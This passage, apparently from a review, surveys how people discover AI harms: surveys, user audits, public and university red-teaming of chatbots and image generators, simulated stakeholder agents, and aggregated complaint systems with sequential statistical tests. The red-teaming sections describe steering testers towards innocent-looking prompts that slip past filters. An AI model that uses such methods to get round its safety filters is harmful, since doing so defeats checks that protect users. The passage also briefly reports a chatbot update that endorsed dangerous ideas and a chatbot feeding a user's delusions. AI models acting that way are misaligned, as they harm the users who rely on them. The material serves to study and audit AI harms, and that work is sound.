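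Majority voting also works less well for rare but terrible harms, because only two readers out of 16 may think of one, and those two may be right. Tantalaki and colleagues therefore also publish the complete counts, including those for harms that lost the vote.

### Giving people the system itself

In a user audit, people try out a system and report what it does wrong. They can use knowledge that a developer's staff may lack, such as how people in their town mix two languages, what a form means in their line of work, or which images their neighbours would find offensive. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) cites earlier research in which ordinary users found subtle failures that experts had overlooked, especially ones that arise only in specific contexts. It also describes WeAudit, a tool that guides users through an audit of an image generator. Users explore and inspect the outputs, reflect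 on them, report problems, and then discuss and verify their findings.

*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind covered here. The researchers, most of them at Google, worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India, and chose cities outside the capitals and biggest hubs. Students attended workshops on AI safety and then spent up to 12 weeks trying to make image generators produce harmful pictures. This is a form of red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The organisers steered the students towards prompts that look innocent, because these are harder for filters to catch.

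A student typed a prompt and saw 12 images from several models, whose names were hidden. If one of the images was harmful, the student submitted it and explained the harm and how the prompt had produced it. Lecturers checked the submissions and reviewed new prompts with the researchers every week.

524 people submitted 26,139 pairs of prompts and harmful images. Some of the harms, such as symbols that people read as bad omens and breaches of religious norms, did not fit existing safety categories. At a brainstorming session in Nigeria, for example, participants objected to a picture of a cat's eye generated from a Pidgin prompt. People there associate cats with witchcraft, and a reviewer who didn't know this would have seen nothing wrong with the picture.

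The researchers compared their collection with one from an open online challenge, where 104 people used a similar interface to submit 3,025 pairs. The new prompts were much more varied in culture and language. Local knowledge probably explains much of this, but the students also received training, weekly feedback and encouragement to draw on their surroundings, and the comparison can't separate these effects. The total of 26,139 doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter a failure, because the students were looking for failures, some to meet a weekly quota and others for payment per prompt.

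Public testing events compress this work into a few days or weeks. *Reality Check* (2025) describes public red teaming as a complement to expert testing, in which people without special training look for failures and unexpected uses that experts might not consider. More than 2,000 people attacked chatbots from Meta, Google, OpenAI and others at DEF CON, a hacker conference, according to *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*

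*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) describes three later events in 2024. The first, a pilot with NIST, was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser invent facts, and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers picked the red team for the second event, held at a cybersecurity conference, from the 30 highest scorers. The third tested models for bias across nine countries and languages in Asia and the Pacific, and Singapore's government is using the findings to develop new tests.

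The meal planner shows why these events are easier to run than to interpret. Getting it to recommend something poisonous proves that it can fail, but not that anybody would ask it such a question at home and follow the advice. Choosing the top scorers for the next round also favours people who are good at making systems fail, who may not be the people most likely to get hurt.

### AI agents as stand-ins

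Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so some researchers have used language models to simulate them. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) tried this for a companion chatbot in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*. They began with five roles, such as developer and end user, and asked a model in each role to list others the chatbot would affect, which added roles such as parent and clinical pharmacist. Agents playing these roles then listed risks and passed them to neighbouring agents in a network, which added more.

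The method ranks each risk by the network positions of the agents who raised it. One version adds up their "betweenness", a measure of how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others. A parent might score highly for connecting agents concerned with home life to agents concerned with technology. The idea is that agents in such positions notice problems that fall between two specialisms.

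The researchers' benchmark came from workshops in which 45 AI practitioners had listed 244 risks without help. Five specialists in AI ethics rated these risks for qualities such as severity and novelty. On a five-point scale, the networked agents scored 3.48 for novelty, against 2.98 for agents without the network and 2.32 for a single prompt to a model. But the evaluation used only the 108 practitioner risks (44%) that matched something a machine had produced. The machines produced no match for the other 56%, and the scores don't measure whether the agents had ideas that the practitioners lacked.

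The simulated parent worried that people would rely on the chatbot too much and neglect real relationships. This was one of the top-scoring risks and scored 5 for novelty, although over-reliance on AI had topped the Collective Intelligence Project's poll three years earlier. Voters in that poll were thinking more about understanding and judgement than about friendship.

A second experiment tested whether the agents' list could help people think through risks. Forty young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, worked in 11 teams. Five teams received risks from the practitioners' workshops, and six received the same number from the agents. Each team then considered what those risks would lead to, and what would follow from that. Teams with the agents' list wrote down 21.1 risks on average, against 15.6 for the others. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the whole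 difference came from later consequences.

This result is encouraging, but the experiment counted ideas without checking whether any would come true. The lists also differed in style. The practitioners' list had terse entries such as "Possibilities of scams", while the agents' list had plain sentences about what might happen to someone. Clearer writing could account for some of the extra ideas.

Simulated stakeholders can suggest things to investigate, but they can't supply evidence that anything has happened. A model playing a patient with a strong accent might suggest that an AI scribe will mishear drug names, but only a real patient or doctor can report that it did. Zhou and colleagues warn that their agents may caricature marginalised groups, and insist that nobody should submit the output to auditors or regulators in place of real testimony. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025), which also has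 a model invent stakeholders and predict what they would consider risky, accepts that the simulations may miss the complexity of real situations and proposes adding feedback from real people.

### Who turns up

Mun and colleagues acknowledge that people who join online surveys tend to be comfortable with technology, and their own respondents were mostly English speakers in the United States. Quotas for age and ethnicity don't correct for this. The Collective Intelligence Project matched its voters to the census, but found its six speakers by contacting the first few people who had volunteered. ECHO's students answered on behalf of patients and hospitals. Some had probably been patients, but few are likely to have managed a hospital, and the team recommends recruiting people who hold each role.

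Organisers can make it easier to take part. The African universities in *Going PLACES* offered certificates or internet data as well as payment, and in all four places local lecturers supervised the students and were available to help. Paying people and working through someone they know can reach people who would never see an advertisement for a hacking contest, though it won't produce a random sample.

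Taking part can also be most distressing for the people with the most to contribute. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites work in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did. That is a good reason to invite them, but taking part means provoking insults against themselves. Rastogi and colleagues let students drop out at any time without penalty and, in Punjab, paid for a counsellor. About 39% of the students there used the service.

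### How the question steers the answer

The description of Tech-X 10 mentions expert knowledge and creative problem-solving but no faults, which may have helped persuade 85% of participants that it should exist. The harm questions encouraged the opposite view, since they asked people to think of a harm. Fewer than 4% answered that developing their chosen application would cause no harm. Mun and colleagues recommend testing other wordings and orders. Showing half the sample the questions in reverse order would be an easy first step.

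The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements it could not act on, including one that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. It set this rule in advance and disclosed it, which is good practice. Even so, its finding that people want regulation comes from a vote that did not include the option of stopping work on AI.

Some of ECHO's scenarios almost state the harm that participants are asked to identify. One describes a program that overlooks a young mother's condition, which "could be dangerous", and 80% of the answers included worse health for the patient, the highest share in any of the patient scenarios. Although the team had first tested the wording on 30 students, some participants ticked "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios that contained no violence. The team suggests adding questions to check that people have understood.

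### Imagined harm and suffered harm

Most of the methods above record how people react to imagined harms. People can say that a false entry in their medical record would worry them, but someone who has had one can also say how they discovered it, who refused to correct it and which appointments they lost because of it. User audits come closer to recording experienced harm because the faulty output is real, but the tester went looking for it and usually suffers nothing beyond the unpleasantness of seeing it.

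Testers also tend to start with no history with a chatbot, while many people now use chatbots that adapt to them over months. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that simulated audits miss harms that develop from this history, and that many projects consult communities while designing a tool but don't return once it is in use. A researcher with a new account could not easily reproduce what a chatbot tells someone who has confided in it every night for a year. The paper proposes auditing people's own interactions with the system, where these harms occur.

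## How a system for individual reports is built

A reporting system stays open for people to come to when something has gone wrong, whereas a researcher who wants to audit people's own conversations with a chatbot has to find those people first. One complaint rarely proves that an AI system is faulty, but a hundred similar ones might. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) defines a type of system that collects such complaints and analyses them together, and discusses the choices involved in building one.

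### The parts of the design

The design starts with choosing one AI system to evaluate, such as ChatGPT, an AI scribe or an algorithm that several banks use to decide on loans. This choice largely determines who the affected people are, such as loan applicants in the case of the banks' algorithm. An administrator collects the reports and decides exactly what counts as part of the AI system and who may report on it.

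People then report specific experiences with the AI system. The administrator analyses the reports together as they arrive to work out how the AI system behaves, and acts if the analysis gives certain results. Dai and colleagues include action in their definition, so collecting reports that nobody reads would not qualify.

Analyzing reports together can reveal patterns that one person can't see. For example, someone who is refused a loan may suspect discrimination, but she can't see what happened to other applicants. If hundreds of applicants send reports, a non-profit might discover that the bank's algorithm refuses Black applicants in good financial health unusually often, and start gathering evidence for a lawsuit. Similarly, a hospital might learn from its doctors' reports that an AI scribe's errors cluster around drugs that patients take on a schedule. It could warn its staff immediately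 and raise the problem with the supplier.

Automated monitoring misses some problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in running services, which engineers can often measure directly. Sidhu and colleagues think developers and deployers may be unable to detect some harms spread across many people, and can learn of them only from the people affected.

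### Designing the form

According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), any reporting system needs rules about which events people should report, what information they should give, who must or may report, and who receives the results. For AI, deciding who may report is difficult. A person whose chatbot keeps telling him he has been chosen for a special mission may see nothing wrong, so Dai and colleagues suggest that users' friends and relatives could report too. The administrator of a reporting system for an AI scribe could accept reports only from doctors, who can judge a clinical error quickly, but this would exclude patients.

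The location of the form also affects who uses it. A button inside a chatbot lets people report a problem while it is fresh, but reaches only the chatbot's users. A bank could put a link in every loan decision, including approvals, since an applicant may get a loan on worse terms than she should. Advertising on social media reaches people whom the company does not want to contact, though it mostly reaches people who already spend a lot of time online.

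Longer forms give the administrator more to work with, but fewer people finish them. At one extreme, Dai and co-workers designed a statistical test for unfair treatment that uses only the reporter's demographic details. At the other, doctors using a scribe can describe a mistake in their own words and attach the draft and their edits. A loan applicant's report could fall somewhere between the two. This one is invented:

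| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| System | Online loan decisions at Northfield Bank |
| Date of decision | 3 November 2026 |
| Who is reporting | The applicant |
| What happened | I asked for $12,000 to replace my van and got a refusal in under a minute. |
| Reason the bank gave | Time in current job too short |
| Why this seems wrong | I've done the same job for six years, but the agency gives me a new contract every two years. |
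| Finances | Income $48,000, other debts $3,000, no missed payments |
| About you (optional) | Woman, 41, Black |
| Effect on you | I lost two weeks' work and borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. |
| Evidence | Refusal letter attached |
| Permissions | You may contact me. Do not publish my account. |

The administrator can't tell from this report whether the bank discriminated. The demographic answers would help it check whether the algorithm treats Black women worse than other applicants. The remark about contracts, which a form made entirely of tick boxes would not have recorded, points to another possible cause that the form's designers might never have thought of. If other agency workers describe the same thing, the administrator can ask the bank how its algorithm counts years of employment.

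A transcript is the chatbot equivalent of the refusal letter. It helps engineers reproduce a fault, but it may contain intimate details about the user and other people. A relative who reports a problem may not have the transcript, and a single exchange can look harmless when the problem is spread over weeks of conversation. It therefore makes sense to let people attach all or part of a transcript without requiring one.

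Privacy also depends on what the administrator does with reports after receiving them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which takes complaints about banks and other financial companies, used to publish people's descriptions of what happened only with their consent, which they could withdraw at any time (CFPB, *How we share complaint data*). Access inside the agency was harder to control. A 2019 report by the bureau's inspector general, *Bureau Efforts to Share Consumer Complaint Data Internally Are Generally Effective* (Federal Reserve OIG), sampled 63 users of a tool that showed complainants' personal details. The bureau had approved 11 of them more than a year earlier and had not checked since whether they still needed access.

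Finally, people need a reason to report. An administrator could pay for reports that describe a real problem, but this may attract people who look for faults just to make money. It could instead publish running summaries, so that people can see that others have had the same experience and that their own report would add something, but people may then report whatever is already at the top of the summaries. If reports lead to changes, telling the people who reported about those changes is probably safer.

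### Who runs it

A developer is best placed to investigate reports about its own system. It knows when it changed the model, can look up the logs behind a complaint, and can fix the fault itself. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within about a week, after users complained online that it endorsed dangerous ideas. But a developer can define the problem too narrowly, ignore the results or keep them secret.

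Developers can also study usage without waiting for reports. Anthropic's Clio sorts conversations with its model Claude into clusters to discover unexpected uses. The clusters include conversations from people who would never file a report, but a cluster about debt doesn't show which users felt harmed by the advice.

A deployer usually can't rewrite the product, but it can change how its staff use it, and the supplier has a reason to listen to a paying customer. How hard the deployer pushes the supplier for fixes depends on its own interests. A hospital wants accurate notes, as its patients do. A bank, however, would be gathering evidence against itself if it collected reports of discrimination by its loan algorithm.

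An outside body such as a non-profit can pursue findings that would embarrass the bank, but it knows little beyond what people put in their reports. It may not know how many people applied for loans, or when the bank last updated the algorithm. It can't change the system either, so it has to work through publicity or the courts. Funding is another weakness. Foundations fund many outside audits, and Dai and colleagues note that many of the auditors disappear. One example is UberCheats, a browser extension that won praise but no longer exists.

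Government agencies are outside bodies too, but they have public money and sometimes the power to make companies respond. Government agencies run both of the established systems that Dai and colleagues compare.

### Vaccine reports and consumer complaints

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of possible side effects after vaccination. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the US Food and Drug Administration run it. A report names the vaccine and the health problem and gives some details about the patient. The agencies look for health problems that are reported unusually often after a particular vaccine. When they find one, they investigate further and may warn the public.

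Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, among people who had recently been vaccinated. Researchers later analysed the VAERS reports and found that the cases were concentrated in younger men. A doctor with a handful of patients could hardly have seen this pattern, and researchers could not have found it if the reports had left out the patients' age and sex.

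The CFPB focuses on getting an answer for each person who complains. It received more than 6.6 million complaints in 2025 and sent 90% of them to the companies concerned, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). A company has 15 days to reply, or 60 if it sends an interim explanation first. Companies closed 53% of the complaints with only an explanation. They reported giving non-monetary relief, such as correcting a credit record, in another 37%, and they paid money in less than 1%.

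This gives people a much stronger reason to report than VAERS does. Someone whose credit record contains another person's debt may get it removed by complaining, while a patient who reports a side effect mostly helps other people. But Dai and colleagues think that answering complaints one at a time leaves the underlying problem in place. They write that, as far as they know, insights from the complaint database "have not triggered further enforcement or legislative action".

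That claim looks too strong. The inspector general's 2019 report describes a tool the CFPB launched in 2017 to detect statistically significant changes in the number of complaints. A "Spike Committee" of staff from the supervision and enforcement division managed the response. The inspector general also interviewed 30 employees who used the complaint data. Just over half used it to supervise companies, for example to help choose which ones to examine. Several said it helped with enforcement actions by pointing to possible violations or supporting leads from examinations.

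Later sources also link complaints to the CFPB's enforcement and rulemaking. Federal Reserve OIG's *The CFPB Can Enhance Certain Aspects of Its Enforcement Investigations Process* (2024) lists complaints among the sources enforcement staff use to find violations that may warrant an investigation. CFPB's *Four million complaints* connects the growth in complaints about credit reporting with new rules the bureau had begun to draft. Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Complaint Process Database* (2025) says that some of the $20 billion the bureau has won for consumers is directly related to individual complaints, but this is an advocacy group's assessment and doesn't specify how much.

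None of these sources names a case that began with a pattern in the complaints, so Dai and colleagues may be right that such cases are rare or hard to trace. But the bureau clearly analysed complaints together and used the results in enforcement. An AI reporting system could likewise get each person a reply and still look for patterns, so people would not be asked to report purely for the public good.

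Outsiders could also look for patterns until August 2026, when the CFPB stopped publishing complainants' accounts and the charts based on them. It said the accounts are unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative, and needlessly damage companies' reputations. Pluta (2026), in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database*, replies that companies had a field for their side, and that the bureau published an account only after the company had confirmed that the person was a customer. He adds that the bureau never presented the complaints as a representative sample.

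Readers can discover an unfamiliar problem in people's accounts without a representative sample, though the bureau is right that accounts from people who chose to complain can't show how common a problem is. *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move* (Jacobs, 2026) describes how ProPublica's data reporter repeatedly used the accounts in investigations. The bureau still collects complaints and shares them with other agencies, and the old accounts remain available. But in new complaints, outsiders will now find it much harder to notice a pattern that officials have missed or chosen not to pursue.

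### False reports, campaigns and overload

Complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rose from about 352,400 in 2019 to 6.6 million in 2025, and 88% of the 2025 total concerned credit reporting. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* reports that the bureau blames part of the increase on credit repair firms that use the complaint process as a business tool, and on social media influencers who urge their followers to complain. People with a bad credit record have a reason to complain even if the record is accurate, because a complaint might get it changed. Reports about an AI loan system would have the same problem if filing one could get a refused application reopened.

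Checking that complainants are real customers keeps out invented people, but not real customers who submit dubious complaints written by someone else. Filtering by wording risks rejecting honest complaints, because people with the same problem and the same chatbot could easily send in nearly identical text. Mondaq, a legal commentary site, describes credit reporting companies' software rejecting batches of complaints that share phrases, and the CFPB has acknowledged that this causes difficulties when people use ChatGPT to draft their complaints.

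It also matters who decides that a complaint is false. In 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints to the CFPB on suspicion of fraud, and one credit reporting company returned more than 90% of them. That company may have received most of the fraudulent complaints, or it may have been quicker to allege fraud. The CFPB leaves these complaints out of its public database, so a company can keep a complaint out of public view by calling it fraudulent. An AI developer that screened reports about its own product could keep them out of public view in the same way.

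The bureau is considering new ways for companies to return complaints that look abusive. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026) notes that the bureau has not explained how it would tell abuse from legitimate campaigning on behalf of many people. An advocacy group that helps 500 tenants report the same faulty screening algorithm would produce a burst of similar reports, and so would a competitor trying to damage the company. One solution is to keep all the reports, mark those that seem connected, and investigate a sample before deciding how much weight to give the rest.

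Even honest reports can overwhelm the staff who read them. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports a proposal to cut the bureau's complaints team by 40% from its size at the start of 2025, although complaints doubled that year. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulated a supervisor of AI models with more reports than it could handle. It compared four ways of choosing reports: in order of arrival, at random, by highest priority, and by balancing priority with variety. The two methods that used priority were better at reducing the most damaging risks, especially those reported by experts. But they could neglect widespread problems reported by ordinary users, which could discourage people from reporting more of them.

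The simulation partly builds in this result. It ranks each report by how easily people could encounter the problem and how much damage it could do, and it sets the scale of damage five times higher for experts' reports than for the public's. A real administrator would not know the damage in advance, but it could guard against a wrong guess by reserving some staff time for reports that look minor, especially when many people send similar ones.

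### Incident databases, bounties and flaw disclosure

Incident databases record events involving every kind of AI system, rather than people's experiences with a particular system. Dai and colleagues cite an entry about police in New Orleans using banned facial recognition software. The harm came from the decision to use the software at all, so the entry contains little information about how often the software misidentifies people.

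Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. This ambiguity makes the totals in a database of events hard to interpret, whereas an administrator looking for patterns in one system wants to know about every recurrence. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and concludes that some uncertainty in such records is unavoidable. The databases are still useful for comparing failures across companies and countries, and they can alert the administrator of a new reporting system to problems that similar products have had.

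In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find faults in its product. It normally deals with each fault separately, and AI developers often limit their bounties to security. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a proposal by 34 specialists to extend bounties to safety and trustworthiness. The specialists also want developers to promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, because terms of service that forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection can deter people from looking for faults.

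The same proposal includes a standard flaw report, in which a researcher would name the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and say which policy it breaks. For a flaw in a model's output, the researcher would also measure how often relevant prompts produce it. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would then pass the report to every affected company. A trick that defeats one model often works on others, so a researcher who tells only one developer may leave the rest exposed.

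Coordinated disclosure suits someone who can test a system repeatedly. The loan applicant can't apply a thousand times to measure how often the bank refuses people like her, and she may not know which company built the algorithm. A reporting system collects her report with those of other applicants, and the administrator compares them. After finding a pattern, the administrator could write a standard flaw report and send it through the coordination center to every bank that uses the same software. Legal protection would help the administrator too, since it may need to test a system to confirm the reports.

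### Whether such a system exists for AI

No public system that fits the full definition appears to be in general use for AI in late 2026. Dai and colleagues knew of none in June. In July, Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. The EU requires companies to report certain serious incidents, but the reports go to different authorities, and nobody has to combine or publish them, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

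Some organisations already use parts of this design internally. Dai and co-workers studied feedback that a hospital system had collected from doctors about an AI scribe. They grouped recent comments to find errors that might endanger patients, but they did so after the fact and had not yet corrected for some doctors commenting more than others. Developers may have similar arrangements. Patients and loan applicants can complain to the organisation concerned, but they usually cannot find out whether anyone has compared their complaint with others about the same system.

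## How reports become evidence of a pattern

One group may file more complaints about a system than another for reasons other than worse treatment. Suppose a bank receives 600 complaints from loan applicants over 50 and 200 from younger ones. Its algorithm may be treating older people worse, but they may also have applied in greater numbers or complain more readily. An administrator can check how many people of each age applied. Finding out how readily they complain is much harder, and this is the main difficulty in using reports as evidence.

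### Why counting isn't enough

Most people who suffer harm don't report it, and the share who do depends on the kind of harm, so a count of reports understates some harms more than others. In Italy, according to *Public salience mobilizes nationwide responses to violence against women* (2026), victims reported only 6.7% of the previous year's incidents of sexual violence, but 19.4% of rapes and attempted rapes.

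People harmed by an AI system may not know that one was involved. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes the filters a harm must pass before it enters a public incident database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise the AI failure behind it, keep a record, and get that record to a person who reports it. The biases at these filters multiply. If harms to patients who speak little English were 20% less likely than harms to other patients to pass each of the four filters, the same amount of harm would produce 41% as many reports.

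The people who do respond are not a random sample either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, draws on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It warns against comparing rates in these ratings with rates in ordinary traffic, because users choose whether to rate. It still treats trends within the ratings as informative, which is reasonable as long as the same kinds of people keep rating.

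### From shares of reports to rates of harm

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone the system could have harmed, such as all loan applicants. A group can be any combination of features, such as Black women aged 35 to 44, and one person can belong to several groups. Groups don't have to be demographic. The researchers suggest grouping patients by the batch of medicine they received, and an administrator could likewise group chatbot users by model version.

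| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ₀ | The group's share of the population |
| μ | The group's share of the reports |
| β | The factor the administrator tests for: is μ greater than β × μ₀? |
| ρ | Reports divided by harms, for the whole population |
| ρ_G | Reports divided by harms, within the group |
| b | The most that ρ_G ÷ ρ could be, by the administrator's assumption |
| RR | Relative risk: the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate |

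The number of reports from a group depends on its size, how often its members suffer harm, and how many reports each harm produces. Dividing the group's reports by everybody's reports gives

*μ = μ₀ × RR × (ρ_G ÷ ρ)*

and rearranging gives

*RR = (μ ÷ μ₀) ÷ (ρ_G ÷ ρ)*

If the group is over-represented among reports by a factor of at least β, and its ratio of reports to harms is at most b times the average, then its relative risk is at least β/b. The paper's example uses β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, which gives a relative risk of at least 1.4, meaning that the group suffers harm at least 40% more often than average.

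In a hypothetical example, a bank wrongly refuses 1,000 of its 10,000 applicants and the administrator receives 400 reports, so ρ is 0.4. One group makes up 10% of applicants (1,000) and sends 17.5% of the reports (70). If its ratio of reports to harms is at most 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5, those 70 reports imply at least 140 wrongful refusals, or 14% of the group, compared with 10% of all applicants. A real administrator wouldn't know the total number of wrongful refusals but doesn't need it, because it cancels out of the formula.

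The finding no longer holds if the group reports readily enough. With a ratio of 0.7, or 1.75 times the average, 70 reports imply only 100 wrongful refusals, the same 10% rate as for everyone else. The reports are therefore consistent with equal treatment when b equals β, and if b is higher, the bank may even be treating the group better than average.

The ratio also counts mistaken reports. A group's ratio may be high because its members report more of the harm they suffer, or because they often report things that weren't harmful. The formula works in both cases, but the administrator has to allow for both when choosing b.

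Unequal reporting can also hide harm. If the bank wrongly refuses a group twice as often as average, but the group sends half as many reports per refusal, its share of reports matches its share of applicants. The test will then not flag the group however many reports arrive, so the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that a system is fair. Very large groups cause a separate problem, because a group that makes up 60% of applicants can't be over-represented by a factor of more than 1.67, even if it sends every report.

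The paper also gives a formula for the group's actual rate of harm, which requires separate assumptions about true and mistaken reports. Suppose β is 1.5, people in the group who were harmed report at twice the population's average reporting rate, and those who weren't harmed report at the average rate. Then the group's reporting rate can reach 1.5 times the average only if at least half its members were harmed. This is a much stronger conclusion than a relative risk, but it depends on two numbers that can't be obtained from the reports.

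### Checking after every report

An administrator will want to check for a pattern whenever new reports arrive. Ordinary significance tests are designed for one check at the end, and each extra check adds to the chance of a false alarm. In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) simulated a trial in which false alarms were supposed to occur 2.5% of the time. Checking 20 times without a correction raised this to between 13% and 15%. A reporting system could easily check hundreds of times, so it needs a sequential test, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a set limit.

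One such test works like gambling. For each group, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the next report will come from that group. Each report multiplies the gambler's money by

*1 + λ × (x − βμ₀)*

where x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the bet, from 0 to 1. If the group's true share of reports is no higher than βμ₀, the bets are fair at best and the gambler shouldn't get rich. In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville proved a limit on luck in such games: a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a probability α of ever reaching 1/α dollars. With α = 0.1, for example, the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most 10%. Because the limit covers the whole game, the administrator can check after every report.

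Twenty-nine groups mean 29 gamblers who might get lucky, so the test divides α by the number of groups. Each gambler now needs $290. Dai, Gradu and colleagues add up logarithms instead of multiplying dollars, which makes the threshold

*ln(number of groups ÷ α) = ln(29 ÷ 0.1) = 5.67*

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population but 40% of the reports. If the test uses β = 1.5 and fixes the bet at 1, βμ₀ is 0.15. Each report from the group multiplies the money by 1.85 and adds 0.615 to the evidence, while each report from anyone else multiplies the money by 0.85 and subtracts 0.163 from the evidence. On average, a report adds 0.4 × 0.615 − 0.6 × 0.163, or about 0.149, so the evidence crosses the threshold after about 38 reports. The exact number depends on their order.

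A fixed bet of 1 works well here because the group is so heavily over-represented. If the group made 18% of the reports, it would still be above the 15% line, but a gambler betting 1 would lose money on average and might never raise the alarm. Even with the best bet, about 0.24, the test would need roughly 1,700 reports. The published method therefore adjusts the bet after each report, using the reports received so far.

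Testing more groups requires relatively few extra reports. With 115 groups, the threshold rises to 7.05 and the example takes about 47 reports instead of 38. The administrator can therefore test many combinations of age, sex and race without guessing which one the system is harming.

The researchers also tried a sequential Z-test, which counts the group's reports and raises an alarm when the count exceeds the expected number by a wide enough margin. They ran it first with a strict margin, whose guarantee holds from the first report. They also ran it with a narrower, approximate margin that is reliable only after many reports. In the example above, the strict version would need about 82 reports and the approximate one about 41.

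A betting test allows checks at any time, but it can miss more real effects than a test designed for scheduled checks. With 20 scheduled checks, Sokolova and Sokolov found that a betting test detected a real effect 72.3% of the time, while a standard design built for that schedule detected it 86.1% of the time. When they monitored continuously, the betting test did better. A hospital that reviews complaints about its AI scribe once a month might therefore do better with a scheduled test, while a chatbot company that receives reports every minute has more reason to use a betting test.

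### Replaying the vaccine reports

The researchers first tried their tests on a known problem, the raised risk of myocarditis in young men after COVID-19 vaccination. They took myocarditis reports from VAERS, the US vaccine reporting system, and divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by sex and age. They then ran the tests on the reports in the order they arrived, with α = 0.1. Every test flagged men aged 18–29 first.

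| Test | Men 18–29, β = 2 | Men 18–29, β = 3 | Boys 12–17, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate Z-test | 34 reports (22 February 2021) | 70 (30 March) | 256 (10 May) |
| Strict Z-test | 69 (28 March) | 111 (20 April) | 530 (30 May) |
| Betting test | 61 (23 March) | 80 (5 April) | 241 (8 May) |

The alarms for boys came later partly because regulators did not authorise the vaccine for ages 12–15 until May. The order of the reports also mattered. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times and tested at β = 2, the approximate Z-test flagged at least one group by the hundredth report in every shuffle, the betting test in about 80 shuffles, and the strict Z-test in about 20.

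They chose β = 2 by assuming that no group would send mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. On that assumption, an alarm shows only that some people in the group really had myocarditis. The result at β = 3 is more persuasive, because overreporting alone could explain it only if young men sent about three times as many reports per case as vaccinated people in general.

US vaccine advisers considered the same risk on 23 June 2021, three months after the betting test's first alarm. *Use of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine After Reports of Myocarditis Among Vaccine Recipients* (2021) describes an elevated risk, particularly in males aged 12–29, and the advisers' conclusion that the benefits of vaccination clearly outweighed it. The three-month gap overstates the test's advantage, because the advisers had to weigh benefits and risks as well as spot a pattern. Still, investigators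 could have used an alarm in March to decide whom to study.

### Simulating complaints about mortgages

The second experiment is closer to an AI reporting system. Journalists at The Markup, an American news site, had found racial disparities in mortgage approvals in 2019, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai, Gradu and colleagues took the records of about 183,000 applicants to three large lenders and formed 115 groups by sex, race and age. They counted each refusal of an applicant with a healthy debt-to-income ratio as a harm.

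Nobody had collected reports from these applicants, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. In the first, refused applicants with healthy finances reported 90% of the time, and those in the worst financial state 10% of the time. In the second, everybody who was refused reported. The third reversed the first, so that applicants with the weakest case complained most. The betting test gave these averages over 100 random orderings:

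| Who complains | Highest ρ_G ÷ ρ | Reports to first alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk | Reports to first alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 1.4 | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 2.3 | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 2.7 | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The groups that the test flagged really had been treated worse, even when most complaints came from people with poor finances. With β = 1.2 and b = 2.7, the formula guarantees only that a flagged group's relative risk is at least 0.44, so the group could be much safer than average. The test did better than this because, in these data, the groups that sent too many reports also suffered more harm. An administrator couldn't count on this with another lender.

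The approximate Z-test was faster but less dependable. At β = 1.6, with mostly weak complaints, it stopped after 271 reports on average, and the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05, barely above normal. This may be an error, since the average was 1.47 at β = 1.4 and 1.58 at β = 1.8. But such a result is possible, because the statistical guarantee covers only over-representation in the reports, and inferring harm from that depends on the assumption about b.

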